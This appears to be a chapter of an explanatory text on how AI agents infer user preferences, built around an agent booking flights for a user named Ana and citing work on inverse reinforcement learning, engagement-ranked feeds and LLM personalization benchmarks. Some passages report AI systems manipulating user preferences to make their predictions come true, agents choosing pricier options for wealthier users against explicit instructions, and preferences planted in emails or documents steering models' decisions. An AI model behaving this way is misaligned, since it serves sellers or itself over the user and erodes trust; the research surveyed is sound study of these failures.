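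The agent could ask whether she picked the flights herself. If it initially thought there was a 50% chance that a company rule applied, a reliable answer would be worth about 5.5 points for the Lisbon booking, slightly less than the 6 points we have been deducting for a question. Asking which flight she wants would be worth 22 points. But knowing about the rule would also help the agent interpret her other work trips, and it might find the rule in the company's travel policy without asking anyone.

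### Many reward functions, one pattern of behaviour

Even if Ana chose freely and the agent knows exactly how she chooses, her preference may not be identifiable, meaning that the agent could never single it out from the available evidence. The all-zero reward function is one obstacle. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) lists two others: rescaling a reward function leaves behaviour unchanged, and a person may never have faced the choice that would separate two candidate reward functions.

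Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out how much ambiguity remains even with unlimited data. Part of it comes from potential shaping, which changes the reward for moving from state s to state s′ by action a:

R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here Φ assigns a number to each state and γ is the discount on later rewards. Without discounting, Φ adds the same amount to the reward for entering a state as it subtracts from the reward for leaving it. Suppose Ana flies to Lisbon through Frankfurt. One reward function gives her 0 for reaching Frankfurt and 40 for reaching Lisbon. Another gives her 30 for Frankfurt and 10 for Lisbon. Both add up to 40, so they predict the same bookings however many trips the agent observes. But an agent that learned the second one might suggest a weekend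 in Frankfurt.

Chance creates a different ambiguity. If Ana accepts a tight connection that fails one time in ten, her choices show only what that gamble is worth to her on average:

| Making the connection | Missing it | Average if 10% fail | Average if 40% fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 90 | 60 |
| 95 | 45 | 90 | 75 |

If a direct flight is worth 70 to her, she would prefer the connection on her usual route under the values in either row. On a route where 40% of connections fail, she would prefer the direct flight under the first row's values but still prefer the connection under the second's. Skalse and colleagues prove that when an action's reward may depend on its outcome, and the outcome probabilities change, behaviour in the old situation puts essentially no limit on what the learned function implies in the new one. An agent can do better if it has other information, such as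 how much people generally mind missing a flight.

### Which differences matter

Ambiguity is harmless when every remaining candidate leads to the same decision. If f(R) is the behaviour that a reward function R produces and g(R) is the decision the agent has to make, then behaviour is sufficient if, for the true function R* and every other candidate R′,

f(R′) = f(R*) implies g(R′) = g(R*)

Evidence that shows only how Ana ranks two known flights may be enough for the agent to choose between them, but not to decide whether to interrupt her with a question. For that, the agent also needs to know how much she cares, because asking helps little if the wrong flight would suit her almost as well.

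If a person always picked the better flight, an agent could learn only how they rank the flights. The agent can learn more if the person sometimes makes mistakes. The Boltzmann model assumes that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, so the rate of mistakes shows how strong a preference is. This works only if the person's mistakes follow that pattern. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers a person who is still finding out which actions are best for them. If the observer assumes only that the person's average loss from poor choices shrinks towards zero, it can learn the preferred action in each state but nothing general about the rest of their preferences.

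### A rational Ana and an anti-rational Ana

The agent may also have to learn how Ana turns her preferences into choices. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call this process a planner. A planner p takes a reward function R and produces a policy π, so p(R) = π. It includes all of Ana's reasoning, biases and mistakes. The agent observes π and has to work out both p and R.

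Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward function fits any behaviour, given a suitable planner. Three of their constructions would explain everything Ana has ever done:

| Planner | Reward function |
|---|---|
| Perfectly rational: always takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever Ana does in each situation, 0 for anything else |
| Perfectly anti-rational: always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever Ana does, 0 for anything else |
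| Indifferent: does what Ana does, whatever the rewards | 0 for everything |

The proof assumes the agent knows Ana's policy perfectly, so more observations can't help. The choice between these explanations wouldn't matter if the agent only had to predict what Ana does. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a blog post on this result, makes the same point about scientific theories with identical predictions. But Ana's agent has to act for her, so the choice matters. If she is rational, it should book the direct flight she would have booked, but if she is anti-rational, it should book anything else.

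An obvious reply is that the agent should prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces something, and argue that this makes matters worse:

1. Running the planner on the reward function produces Ana's policy, so no pair that fits can be much simpler than the policy itself.
2. A program can build each of the three pairs above from the policy with a few extra lines, so they are about as simple as a pair can be.
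3. A sensible explanation also has to specify which of Ana's actions are mistakes, and how bad they are. The policy doesn't contain that information, so the program has to be longer.

Simplicity also can't distinguish a sensible explanation from its opposite. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that treats every reward as its negative. Then −p applied to −R gives the same policy as p applied to R, because the two minus signs cancel. The minus signs add almost nothing to the length of the program, but they reverse everything Ana is taken to want.

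The third step is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it by noting that human biases are intricate and that long efforts to find a simple theory of them have failed. They prove the other results, assuming that the programming language can express basic operations such as negation briefly. The mirror image alone shows that simplicity doesn't identify a preference.

We reject the idea that Ana is anti-rational because of what we already believe about people. Nothing in her bookings rules it out. We rely on such beliefs in more ordinary cases too. Suppose Ana always books two days before she leaves and pays €60 extra as a result. She may like to keep her plans open, in which case the agent should wait. Or she may put off dull jobs, in which case it should book early and save her the money.

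### When the choice model is wrong

Most systems avoid this problem by assuming a choice model, usually the Boltzmann model. Some errors in the model do limited harm. If the agent has the wrong β, it will misjudge how strong Ana's preferences are, but with enough bookings it will still rank the flights correctly.

A systematic bias can make an agent infer the wrong ranking of a person's options. Suppose avoiding a stop is worth €120 to Ana on the day she travels, but when she books a month ahead she gives that future comfort only half its value. If the direct flight costs €80 more, she weighs €60 of comfort against the extra €80 and usually takes the cheaper flight. An agent that assumes the Boltzmann model will conclude that avoiding a stop is worth €60 to her. It will keep booking cheap flights that leave her €40 worse off by her judgement on the day, and every new booking will make it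 more confident in its estimate.

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, analysed how far real behaviour can depart from the assumed model before the inference fails. That analysis counted two reward functions as either equivalent or different, so it couldn't separate small errors from large ones. In a follow-up, Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measured the distance between the learned reward function and the true one. The distance is zero when both rank all policies in the same order. If f is the assumed choice model and g is how people really choose, the main condition for f to be robust is

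if f(R₁) = g(R₂), then distance(R₁, R₂) ≤ ε

where R₂ is the true reward function, R₁ is one the agent could learn from the resulting behaviour, and ε is the largest acceptable error. They conclude that very mild errors in the choice model can cause very large errors in the inferred reward.

This is a worst-case standard, because the condition must hold for every reward function under consideration. It doesn't show that a typical error is large, and an agent that can rule out strange reward functions in advance may do better. But the worry has some experimental support. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites experiments in which wrong choice models led to large errors that shrank as the models improved. It also cites work showing that a wrong assumption about which options a person had can be catastrophic. An agent that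 didn't know about the hidden flights on Ana's booking site would make that kind of mistake.

### Choices that people regret

Even an agent that predicts Ana's choices perfectly may give her something she doesn't want. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) gives the example of a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host might refill the bowl, but the guest may be hoping someone will take it away.

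They model a person scrolling through a feed as two decision-makers. System 2 thinks ahead, while system 1 reacts to whatever is on the screen. After each item, system 2 still has something to gain from continuing with probability q. Once system 2 has had enough, system 1 carries on anyway with probability p after each item. If v is the average value of an item to system 2 and W is the value of what the person could be doing instead, then

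expected utility = (v − W) / (1 − q) − pW / (1 − p)

expected number of items = 1 / (1 − q) + p / (1 − p)

In each formula, the first term covers the part of the session that the person wants and the second covers the part where she can't stop. With v = 2 and W = 1, three kinds of content might compare like this:

| Content | q | p | Items viewed | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.80 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
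| Better | 0.89 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Harder to stop | 0.80 | 0.80 | 9 | 1 |

A platform that measures only session length can't distinguish the second row from the third. If it makes ordinary content steadily harder to stop consuming, sessions get longer while the person's utility falls. Once p passes 0.83, a visit has negative expected utility, so the person quits altogether and engagement suddenly drops to zero.

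Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the platform wants its users to be happy, so the result comes from treating behaviour as preference, not from greed. Their model shows how this can happen but not how often it does, and they note that content which is harder to stop watching or reading may also be more enjoyable. They also assume that system 2's wishes are the person's real ones, which is plausible but couldn't be confirmed by scrolling data.

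Users can try to correct the platform through their behaviour, but this is hard work, even when they could say what they want in one sentence. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) gives the example of someone who wants calm music while working but listens for longer once livelier music starts. If she plays ten tracks after a lively song and four after a calm one, an algorithm that maximises listening time will favour lively music until she rejects it more than 60% of the time.

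### What Twitter users said they wanted

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared behaviour with stated preference on Twitter. In February 2023, 806 American users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's algorithm would have shown each of them, based on predicted engagement such as replies and retweets. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts each person followed. Participants then saw all the tweets in random order and said, for each one, whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

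The table shows how the algorithm's selection differed from the chronological one, in standard deviations:

| Measure | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies (political tweets) | +0.24 |
| Reader wants tweets like this (all tweets) | +0.06 |
| Reader wants tweets like this (political tweets) | −0.18 |

Twitter's own experiments found that people spent more time on the platform when the algorithm ranked their tweets. By that measure they preferred the algorithm, but they said they preferred the political tweets from the chronological feed. The difference was modest, and for tweets overall their answers slightly favoured the algorithm.

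People's answers about themselves can be unreliable, and some participants may have been reluctant to admit that they enjoy angry tweets. But these questions avoided a common problem by asking people to judge specific tweets in front of them instead of describing their tastes in general. Their answers corrected the impression one would get from their time on the platform.

Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the ten tweets each person had rated highest out of about twenty. It was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's feed. But the drop in hostility came almost entirely from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. The study can't show what a whole platform ranked by stated preference would look like, because the pool of tweets was so small and half of it had been selected for engagement.

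Some kinds of behaviour match people's stated values better than others. In *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter). Users' stated values correlated on average at 0.30 with the values in posts from accounts they followed, but at −0.15 with the values the algorithm promoted. Reposts matched Democrats' values fairly well (0.41) and Republicans' somewhat less well (0.28), while replies hardly matched either group's (−0.07 and 0.06). People often reply because they disagree, yet code Twitter published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like.

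Epstein and colleagues suggest that the algorithm wrongly treats arguing as a sign of interest and then shows people more to argue with. They haven't tested this causally, and their data on individual engagement came from only 149 people. If they are right, an agent should put more weight on deliberate acts, such as saving an itinerary, than on reactions, such as staring at a shocking fare.

### How an agent can narrow the possibilities

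Armstrong and Mindermann still see a role for inference. People constantly judge what others want and where they have gone wrong, and they often agree, so they must share assumptions that they didn't get from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. A designer can give an agent some of them. For example, "People usually try to get what they want" would rule out the anti-rational Ana.

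Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, propose a more detailed assumption called resource rationality: people make good use of limited time and mental effort. If Ana repeats her last booking, she may be saving herself the trouble of comparing fares, so the agent should treat the choice as weak evidence of what she wants. A choice she made after long thought would be stronger evidence. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that this assumption could avoid the problem with simplicity, because it is about people and not the length of programs. Armstrong and Mindermann doubted a version that explains biases as good strategies in our ancestral environment, because they thought it would be extremely difficult to apply and that it wrongly equates human goals with evolution's.

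Designers can also put known biases into the choice model. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) does this for false beliefs and for hyperbolic discounting, which gives extra weight to whatever is close in time. The program infers a person's preferences, beliefs and biases together. It might consider both that Ana values avoiding a stop at €60 and that she values it at €120 but discounts it when she books early. A few actions often aren't enough to tell which is right. But if she paid €80 extra for a direct flight the day before departure and refused to pay that a month ahead, discounting would be the better explanation.

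A list of biases may leave out an important one, so *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) had a program learn the biases from data instead. With simulated people who had five kinds of bias, learning generally did better than assuming a fixed model. But for some of them who made no random errors, it did worse than assuming perfect rationality.

Observing a person in different circumstances removes some of the ambiguity. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) proves that behaviour under the same reward function in two sufficiently different environments can identify that function up to an added constant. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives conditions under which observing several people with the same reward function but different environments is enough. For Ana,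 changing fares provide some of this variety, and holidays she pays for herself would help separate her taste from her employer's rule. But these proofs assume that the observer knows how people choose, so varied circumstances don't rule out the anti-rational Ana.

An agent can also combine different kinds of evidence. Skalse and colleagues prove that two sources together leave less ambiguity than either alone if each can settle something that the other can't. Most of the sources they studied left similar ambiguities as long as the environment stayed the same, so more of the same sort of data may add little. Asking the person can reveal why she acted as she did. If she says "My company makes me fly direct", the agent learns the reason for her direct flights, which it couldn't learn from a hundred more work trips.

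### Whether preferences are the right target

All these methods aim to find Ana's preferences so that the agent can satisfy them, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue is the wrong goal for a general-purpose assistant. A preference is only a ranking, which people form from reasons and values, such as wanting to be rested for a meeting. Without knowing the reasons, an agent can't tell how the ranking should extend to new situations. Some preferences are also incomplete. A person choosing between a democratic country where she might be poor and a secure one without political freedom may find neither option better but not consider them equal. Preferences also change, so an agent would have to decide whether to serve the old ones or the new.

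They propose that an AI system should instead meet the standards of its role. A good assistant would admit when it is unsure what someone wants, help with hard choices without making them, respect other people's interests, and let the user's values develop without manipulating them. The last standard addresses a danger described in *Constructive Alignment* (2026), that a system judged by whether it satisfies the preferences people express can succeed by changing those preferences. Suppose Ana's agent books flights with stops for a year until she gets used to them and starts choosing them herself. The agent would now predict her choices correctly, but only because it had helped to change what she prefers.

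This objection is weaker when the agent is booking a single flight. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list travel planning among the narrow tasks where people can usually weigh one value against another, so a single score is reasonable. They also accept that an assistant has to learn each user's preferences, and treat learning how to help as a separate matter. The agent couldn't work out from the standards of a good assistant whether Ana would pay €80 to avoid changing planes in Frankfurt, though those standards would rule out wearing down her dislike of stops to make its own guesses come true.

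## How assistants infer preferences from edits, choices and past conversations

An assistant built on a language model guesses what a user wants now from text, such as a list of past bookings, emails the user corrected before sending and last month's conversations. It usually lacks the set of candidate reward functions and the formula for how people choose that inverse reinforcement learning starts from. If researchers know the user's real preferences, they can measure how close the assistant's guess comes to the one Bayes' rule would give.

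### Five rounds of flights

Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested how well language models infer preferences from choices, using a simplified version of Lin and colleagues' flight-booking game. In each of five rounds, a model saw the departure time, duration, number of stops and price of three flights and recommended one. A simulated user then revealed their preferred flight. For each of the four features, the user could strongly or weakly prefer high values, strongly or weakly prefer low values, or have no preference. This gives 5^4 = 625 combinations, or 624 excluding the user with no preferences at all. After every round, the researchers tested the model on 100 new sets of flights.

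An ideal Bayesian assistant serves as a comparison. It begins by treating all 624 simulated users as equally likely, and after each round it drops those who would have picked a different flight. Suppose the user chooses a ten-hour flight with two stops for $100 over a direct one for $750. She may want to save money, but some of the simulated users like long journeys or changing planes, so the assistant keeps all three explanations until later choices rule some out.

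| Assistant | Right after one round | Right after five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, untrained | 37% | 37% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, untrained | 40% | 42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, untrained | 45% | 51% |
| Llama 3 70B, untrained | 45% | 58% |
| People playing the assistant | 39% | 47% |
| Gemma 2 9B, trained on right answers | 50% | 61% |
| Gemma 2 9B, trained on the ideal assistant's guesses | 57% | 76% |
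| Ideal Bayesian assistant | 58% | 81% |

Random guessing would get 33%. The people played with only 48 of the 624 users. Most of the untrained models, meaning those without extra training on this task, learned almost nothing after the first round. Telling them to reason step by step made no meaningful difference, and neither did extending the game to 30 rounds.

In the game, as many simulated users want expensive flights as cheap ones, so language models gain nothing from knowing what travellers usually like. That helps explain their low scores after one round, but not why they failed to improve after seeing four more choices.

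Qiu and colleagues then trained three smaller models on records of the game. In one version of the records, the assistant always recommended the right flight. In the other, it recommended the ideal Bayesian assistant's guess, which was often wrong in the early rounds. All three models learned more from the guesses. A single choice is rarely enough to determine which flight the user will want next, so training on right answers partly rewards lucky guesses, whereas the evidence always supports the ideal assistant's guess.

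The models applied what they learned to other tasks. Gemma, trained only on flights, went from 37% to 66% on hotels and from 54% to 73% on a shopping task with real products. The researchers also had the simulated user ask the models to rate, from 1 to 5, how much she cared about price and the other features, and then calculated the best flight from those ratings. This generally worked better than asking directly for a recommendation. Ana could also read and correct such ratings.

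A follow-up study, *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, October 2026), examined why the two kinds of training differ. The Gemma model trained on guesses agreed with the ideal assistant's recommendation 84% of the time, against 69% for the one trained on right answers. The researchers then used simple statistical probes to estimate the user's preferences from each model's internal activity, and calculated the best flight from that estimate. This raised agreement by only two percentage points for the model trained on guesses, but by nine, to 78%, for the model trained on right answers. The second model's internal activity therefore contained more information about the user's preferences than its recommendations reflected.

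Tsvilodub and colleagues also replaced part of that internal activity with activity representing a different preference. The first model's recommendations followed the new preference fairly well, scoring 0.77 out of a perfect 1, while the second's scored 0.52, close to chance. Even the first model doesn't apply Bayes' rule exactly. Its remaining errors seem to come mostly from its estimate of the user rather than from how it turns that estimate into a choice.

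These models are all small by 2026 standards, and newer ones do learn from choices. In *Can an LLM Learn Preferences from Choice Data?*, Kim, Kovach and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5 and models from Google and Anthropic up to 125 past choices by simulated investors, who had divided a budget between two assets knowing that only one would pay out. The models then made recommendations for 25 new problems. Seeing more choices generally improved the recommendations, but the amount of improvement depended on the investor.

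The investors differed in two traits. Someone with high risk aversion gets less and less from each extra dollar. Someone with high disappointment aversion gives the worse outcome extra weight, such as treating a 50% chance as 60%. GPT-5 learned risk aversion much better than disappointment aversion. Gemini did best with investors who were strongly averse to disappointment, and Claude learned well across the widest range. Kim and colleagues point out that disappointment aversion matters greatly for insurance. If Ana hates being stranded more than the odds justify, an agent that learns only her general caution might decide that a refundable fare isn't worth the money.

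### What a model already assumes about travellers

Untrained models did much better with real users. Qiu and colleagues had 500 people state their flight preferences and then choose a flight from each of five sets of three. The models guessed well after seeing one choice but did not improve after seeing more. The researchers attributed this to people's predictable tastes, since most would rather pay less. Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* describes the models as tending to assume that everyone wants the cheapest option.

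The models trained on the ideal assistant's guesses improved from round to round with real people, but only some of them outperformed the untrained versions. One reason is that people's choices often didn't fit the preferences they had just stated, which limited how high any assistant could score. Among people whose choices did fit, the trained models were far ahead of the untrained ones. The trained models also beat the ideal assistant on real users, probably because it treats every choice as an accurate sign of what the person wants, so one careless click can make it rule out the right description of them.

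General knowledge of this kind is very useful at the start. A model trained on a lot of writing about travel can guess, without being told, that someone with a baby would rather not change planes twice. But an agent that relies on such knowledge needs more evidence to recognize unusual tastes. In the earlier example, each direct booking multiplied the odds that Ana prefers direct flights by about 2.7. If an agent starts with a 5% probability that a user has some taste, three pieces of evidence that strong raise it to only 51%. An assistant that hardly updates would keep treating that user like the majority, which is how the smaller group came to be badly served in Park, Donahue and Raghavan's model.

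An assistant can start with a new user by assuming a mix of several typical users' preferences instead of one average user's. *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas, 2026) tested this with a tutor that can answer in six styles, such as rigorous proofs, worked examples or guiding questions. For each question, a student sees two answers and picks one. After the session, the system adds the student's choices to its record of earlier students' choices and uses the full record to estimate a mixture of preference types. The tutor starts each new student with that mixture, then adjusts the weight of each type as the student makes choices.

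Over 24 questions per student, the new method removed 44% to 48% of the avoidable loss of a tutor that picks two styles at random. Avoidable loss excludes the loss that comes from always having to show a second-best answer beside the best one. A version given each student's best settings from the first question would have removed nearly twice as much avoidable loss. However, the students were all language models with written profiles. When two of the researchers judged a sample of the comparisons themselves, they agreed with the simulated students about 73% of the time and with each other 70% of the time.

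### What a correction says about taste

If an assistant drafts an email for Ana and she changes it before sending, her edits give the assistant evidence of her preferences at no extra effort to her. Ge Gao and colleagues set out this idea in 2024 in a framework called PRELUDE. In each round, the assistant writes a draft and the user edits it. The framework measures the change by edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn the draft into the final version. The assistant tries to keep the total edit distance low over many rounds.

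Their method, CIPHER, learns without retraining the model. For an email to a hotel in Lisbon, it would work like this:

1. The assistant finds Ana's most similar past requests and collects the descriptions of her taste that it stored with them, such as "brief and informal".
2. It merges these into one description and writes a draft to match.
3. Ana edits the draft.
4. If she changed very little, the assistant stores the description it used. If she changed a lot, it compares the two versions, writes a new description of what she seems to want and stores that with the request.

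Each description stays linked to the kind of request it came from, so Ana can be brief with hotels and formal with her landlord. She can check the descriptions because they are in plain language. Gao and colleagues tested the method with GPT-4 playing the user, and a simulated user's edits follow its hidden preferences more consistently than a person's would.

A single edit can have many explanations. Suppose Ana cuts an email draft from 120 words to 40, removing the greeting along with other text. She may dislike greetings, or she may have been in a hurry. PREDICT, another method from 2024, splits its guess about a user's preferences into separate parts and checks each against other examples from the same user. If Ana's other emails are all short but most open with a greeting, the method keeps "keep it short" and drops "no greeting". It also writes a new draft based on its current guess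 and compares it with what the user wrote. Any remaining differences show where the guess is incomplete.

Edit distance doesn't always reflect how much an error matters. If Ana changes the arrival date from the 12th to the 13th, the edit distance is tiny, but the error could have cost her a night's hotel. Deleting a polite paragraph may produce an edit distance fifty times as large, even if she hardly cares about the change. Some edits only correct facts, so the assistant can't learn her taste from them. If she sends a draft unchanged, it might be perfect, or she might not have read it. The same uncertainty applies to the permission prompts that Claude Code's users readily approved.

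An assistant also can't learn a preference from edits until it has got that preference wrong. This may partly explain why, in Hyk and Saisubramanian's comparison, CIPHER did worse than the two methods that could ask questions.

Recent work on robots tries to learn more from each correction by using its timing. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026) treats the robot's behaviour before and after a person steps in as two separate sources of evidence, and models how a pattern over time prompts the person to intervene. The same idea would apply to an agent working on Ana's trip. If she stops it only after it has opened a third page of flights with stops, she may be objecting to the direction of the search more than to the last flight on the screen.

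### Reviews, screenshots and daily traces

Some of what people write, such as product reviews, explains their choices. In *A Description is Worth a Million Clicks*, Cruz, Bjerre-Nielsen and colleagues compared two ways of recommending products and books on six datasets from Amazon and Goodreads. Collaborative filtering, the standard method, learns from the purchases and ratings of users with similar records. The other method used GPT-5, without any special training, to make recommendations from item descriptions and the user's own reviews. Collaborative filtering needed roughly a million recorded interactions to match GPT-5, ranging from 0.8 to 10 million on Amazon and 0.3 to 1 million on Goodreads.

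Cruz and colleagues suggest that a purchase records one choice, while a review describes characteristics that many other items share. If Ana writes that a hotel was lovely but the street kept her awake, an agent can consider street noise when it assesses any hotel in Lisbon. Her booking history would only show that she stayed there once. Purchases and reviews worked best together. Reviews probably helped more than social-media posts helped digital twins because a book review is about the kind of item the system has to recommend.

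A much broader source is everything a person does on a computer. In 2025, Omar Shaikh and colleagues described a general user model, which turns observations such as screenshots into statements about the person, each with a level of confidence. When new observations arrive, the system looks up related statements and revises them. Ana's model might begin with "is planning a trip to Lisbon" and later add "is comparing direct flights and seems put off by the price".

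*JARVIS-Bench* (2026) tests how well 54 language models infer a user's preferences from traces of daily life, given five different levels of information. The levels are no history, a short stretch of the user's history, a longer stretch, an explicit profile, and a summary of what the user's survey answers revealed. The last level is meant as an upper bound, because the traces were synthesised using the same summary. A model that does well has shown that it can recover preferences written into the data, whereas much of what a person does in real screen activity has nothing to do with lasting preferences.

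A single search can be weak evidence about the person searching, because people also look things up for colleagues, for relatives and out of curiosity. Suppose, using invented figures, that 1% of travellers need wheelchair assistance, that 90% of them search for flights with it in a given year, and that 2% of other travellers do so for some other reason. If Ana searches once, the probability that she needs assistance is 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.0198), or about 31%, so an agent that stored "Ana uses a wheelchair" would probably be wrong. If she searches again for an unrelated trip the next year, the probability rises to 95%. Ten searches on the same afternoon should count as little more than one, because they all have the same cause.

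### Preferences that hold only in some situations

Even a real and lasting preference may apply to only part of someone's life. *Cupid* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark built around this, with 756 histories of people working with a chat assistant. In each session, the user makes a request in a particular context and shows what they want through feedback over several turns. The model then receives a new request and has to work out which earlier context it resembles. Averaging over all sessions would give the wrong answer. Ana, for example, may want every option laid out when she books for her family but a single recommendation when she books for work.

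*PairPref* (2026) tests the opposite skill, leaving a remembered preference alone when it doesn't apply. It contains 1,227 pairs of situations that involve 45 preferences about things like food, films and routines. One situation in each pair calls for using the preference and the other calls for setting it aside. If an assistant remembers that Ana loves spicy food, for instance, that should guide her own dinner but not the menu for a friend with a bad stomach. The main score is

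Δ = u⁺ − u⁻

where u⁺ is how often the model uses the preference when it should and u⁻ is how often it uses it when it shouldn't. A model that mentions the spicy food every time gets zero, and so does one that never mentions it. Tests that only check whether a model remembers would give the first one full marks.

The harm can be harder to notice when the preference is about style. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) found that a stored preference for short answers can lead a model to leave out information the user needs for a decision. An agent that knows Ana likes brief replies might give her the fare and departure time but drop the warning that she has to collect her bags in Frankfurt and check in again, and she wouldn't know anything was missing.

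The same study included 20 choices that depend on the user's own priorities, such as which kind of life insurance to buy. With a neutral memory, the models almost never made the choice for the user (0% to 3% of answers). With a stored preference for short answers, the Gemini model named one option without explaining the trade-off in 38% of answers, the DeepSeek model in 33%, and another model, Luna, in only 3%. When asked whether to take two young children to Edinburgh by train or plane, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite simply told the user to take the train.

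When the researchers planted a preference in the models' memory, DeepSeek decided for the user in 95% of these answers and Gemini in 80%. A preference planted in an email, a search result or a document had the same effect. So an assistant that reads Ana's inbox could mistake a preference that came from someone else, such as a ticket seller, for hers.

### Preferences that have changed

In the simplest case, the user says that a preference has changed, and the assistant only has to use the newer statement. Small models can fail at this. In *When Context Changes* (2026), a user first says that they learn best visually and later that they prefer reading. They may then mention the visual style again, clearly labelled as an earlier choice. Qwen2.5-7B returned the old preference 14.8% of the time when that reminder was far from the final question, and 36.7% of the time when it was closer. GPT-4o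 never did in either case, so this looks like a weakness of small models. It matters if a developer uses a small model to manage an agent's memory cheaply.

Changes that the user doesn't announce are harder to catch. *STALE* (2026) calls them implicit conflicts, in which a new fact makes an old memory invalid without explicitly contradicting it. For example, someone who cycles to work might mention a leg injury without saying they've stopped cycling, and the assistant might wrongly plan tomorrow's commute by bike. This is the harder of two kinds of implicit conflict, because the new fact is about the person's health and the outdated one is about their commute. To catch it, the assistant has to work out how the injury affects everything else it has stored. Searching its memory for "bike" would turn up the old commute but nothing to suggest that it no longer applies.

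An agent can allow for changes it can't see by giving old evidence less weight. After three direct bookings, Ana's agent estimated a 90% chance that she prefers direct flights. Suppose two years have passed, and the agent estimates a 20% chance that something in her life has changed enough to make those bookings irrelevant, which would return its estimate to the original 30%. The probability is now 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.30, or 78%. The agent would still book the direct flight, but the value of asking her has risen from about 6 points to about 13, which is more than the 6 points it deducts for asking a question. If she has mentioned a new baby or a lost job, the chance of a change is much higher than 20%, and the agent should give the old bookings even less weight.

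Models seem better at recognizing a suitable reply than at writing one. *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) distinguishes preferences that are established, uncertain and revised, each of which calls for a different kind of reply. Models usually picked the suitable reply from a set of candidates. When they had to write the reply themselves, they tended to rely on the stored preference regardless of its status, and the gap between choosing and writing grew to over 35% for uncertain and revised preferences. Training with a reward based on which strategies people preferred helped. Tsvilodub and colleagues similarly found that a model can hold more information about a user than its recommendations reflect.

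How an assistant stores its memories also affects its accuracy, in ways that are hard to predict. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) studies how people want an agent to reply and act. Agents with no memory selected the right preference about their actions 40.3% of the time. The paper also compares several memory systems, including plain files and a product called Mem0. On how a user likes replies to be worded, one model scored 94% for one user with files and 33% with Mem0. For a different user, another model scored 28% with files and 89% with Mem0. The spacing of the scores suggests only about six test cases per user, so these large differences are partly luck, but they give no reason to think that either system is better for everyone.

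### What an agent can infer without being told

An agent that reads someone's email to learn her tastes will also learn other things about her. Mireshghallah (2026), in *Et Tu, Brute?*, ran about 325,000 experiments in which 13 agents chose flights, health insurance or graduate programmes for users whose requests were identical but whose personal details differed. Eight of the models systematically chose more expensive options for wealthier users. Nobody had told them to consider wealth, and they did so even when the only clues to it were in emails unrelated to the task. More capable models were no less prone to this, and Claude Opus 4.8 showed the largest effect.

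Choosing by wealth could be sound inference when the user hasn't said what she wants. If wealthier travellers more often pay to avoid a stop, then Ana's income is evidence about which flight she prefers, just as her dinner in Lisbon was. But a clear instruction should outweigh any guess from her inbox, and some agents went on choosing by wealth even when the user had explicitly asked for the cheapest option. This error also benefits the seller, and someone who sees only the finished booking is unlikely to notice it.

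Privacy settings that blocked the agent from financial details removed most of the difference between richer and poorer users. Blocking other details left the difference unchanged or widened it, by up to 40% for insurance, because the agents relied more on the remaining clues. If Ana hides her job title, her agent may still infer what she can afford from a reminder about school fees.

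## Deciding when to act, ask or show a draft

After inferring what Ana wants from her emails and past trips, an agent has to decide whether to act on the inference or check it with her first. Suppose she is in a meeting, so a question would lose her 10 points. With only its 70/30 prior, the agent should ask, because a reliable answer is worth 18 points. Once her three direct bookings have made the agent 90% sure that she prefers direct flights, the answer is worth about 6 points, so the agent should book the direct flight without asking. Now suppose the ticket is non-refundable and a wrong booking is worth −100 to her instead of 40. A mistake would lose her 200 points, so the answer would be worth about 0.1 × 200 = 20 points and the agent should ask.

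If answers are reliable, the agent should ask whenever

(1 − p) × L > c

where p is the probability that its best guess is right, L is what a wrong booking would lose Ana and c is the cost of asking. Inference raises p, while a question removes the remaining doubt at a price, so both reduce the same expected loss. When a question costs 10 points, the agent should stop asking once it is 83% sure if a mistake loses 60 points, but only once it is 95% sure if a mistake loses 200. The same three bookings can therefore be enough evidence for one ticket and too little for another.

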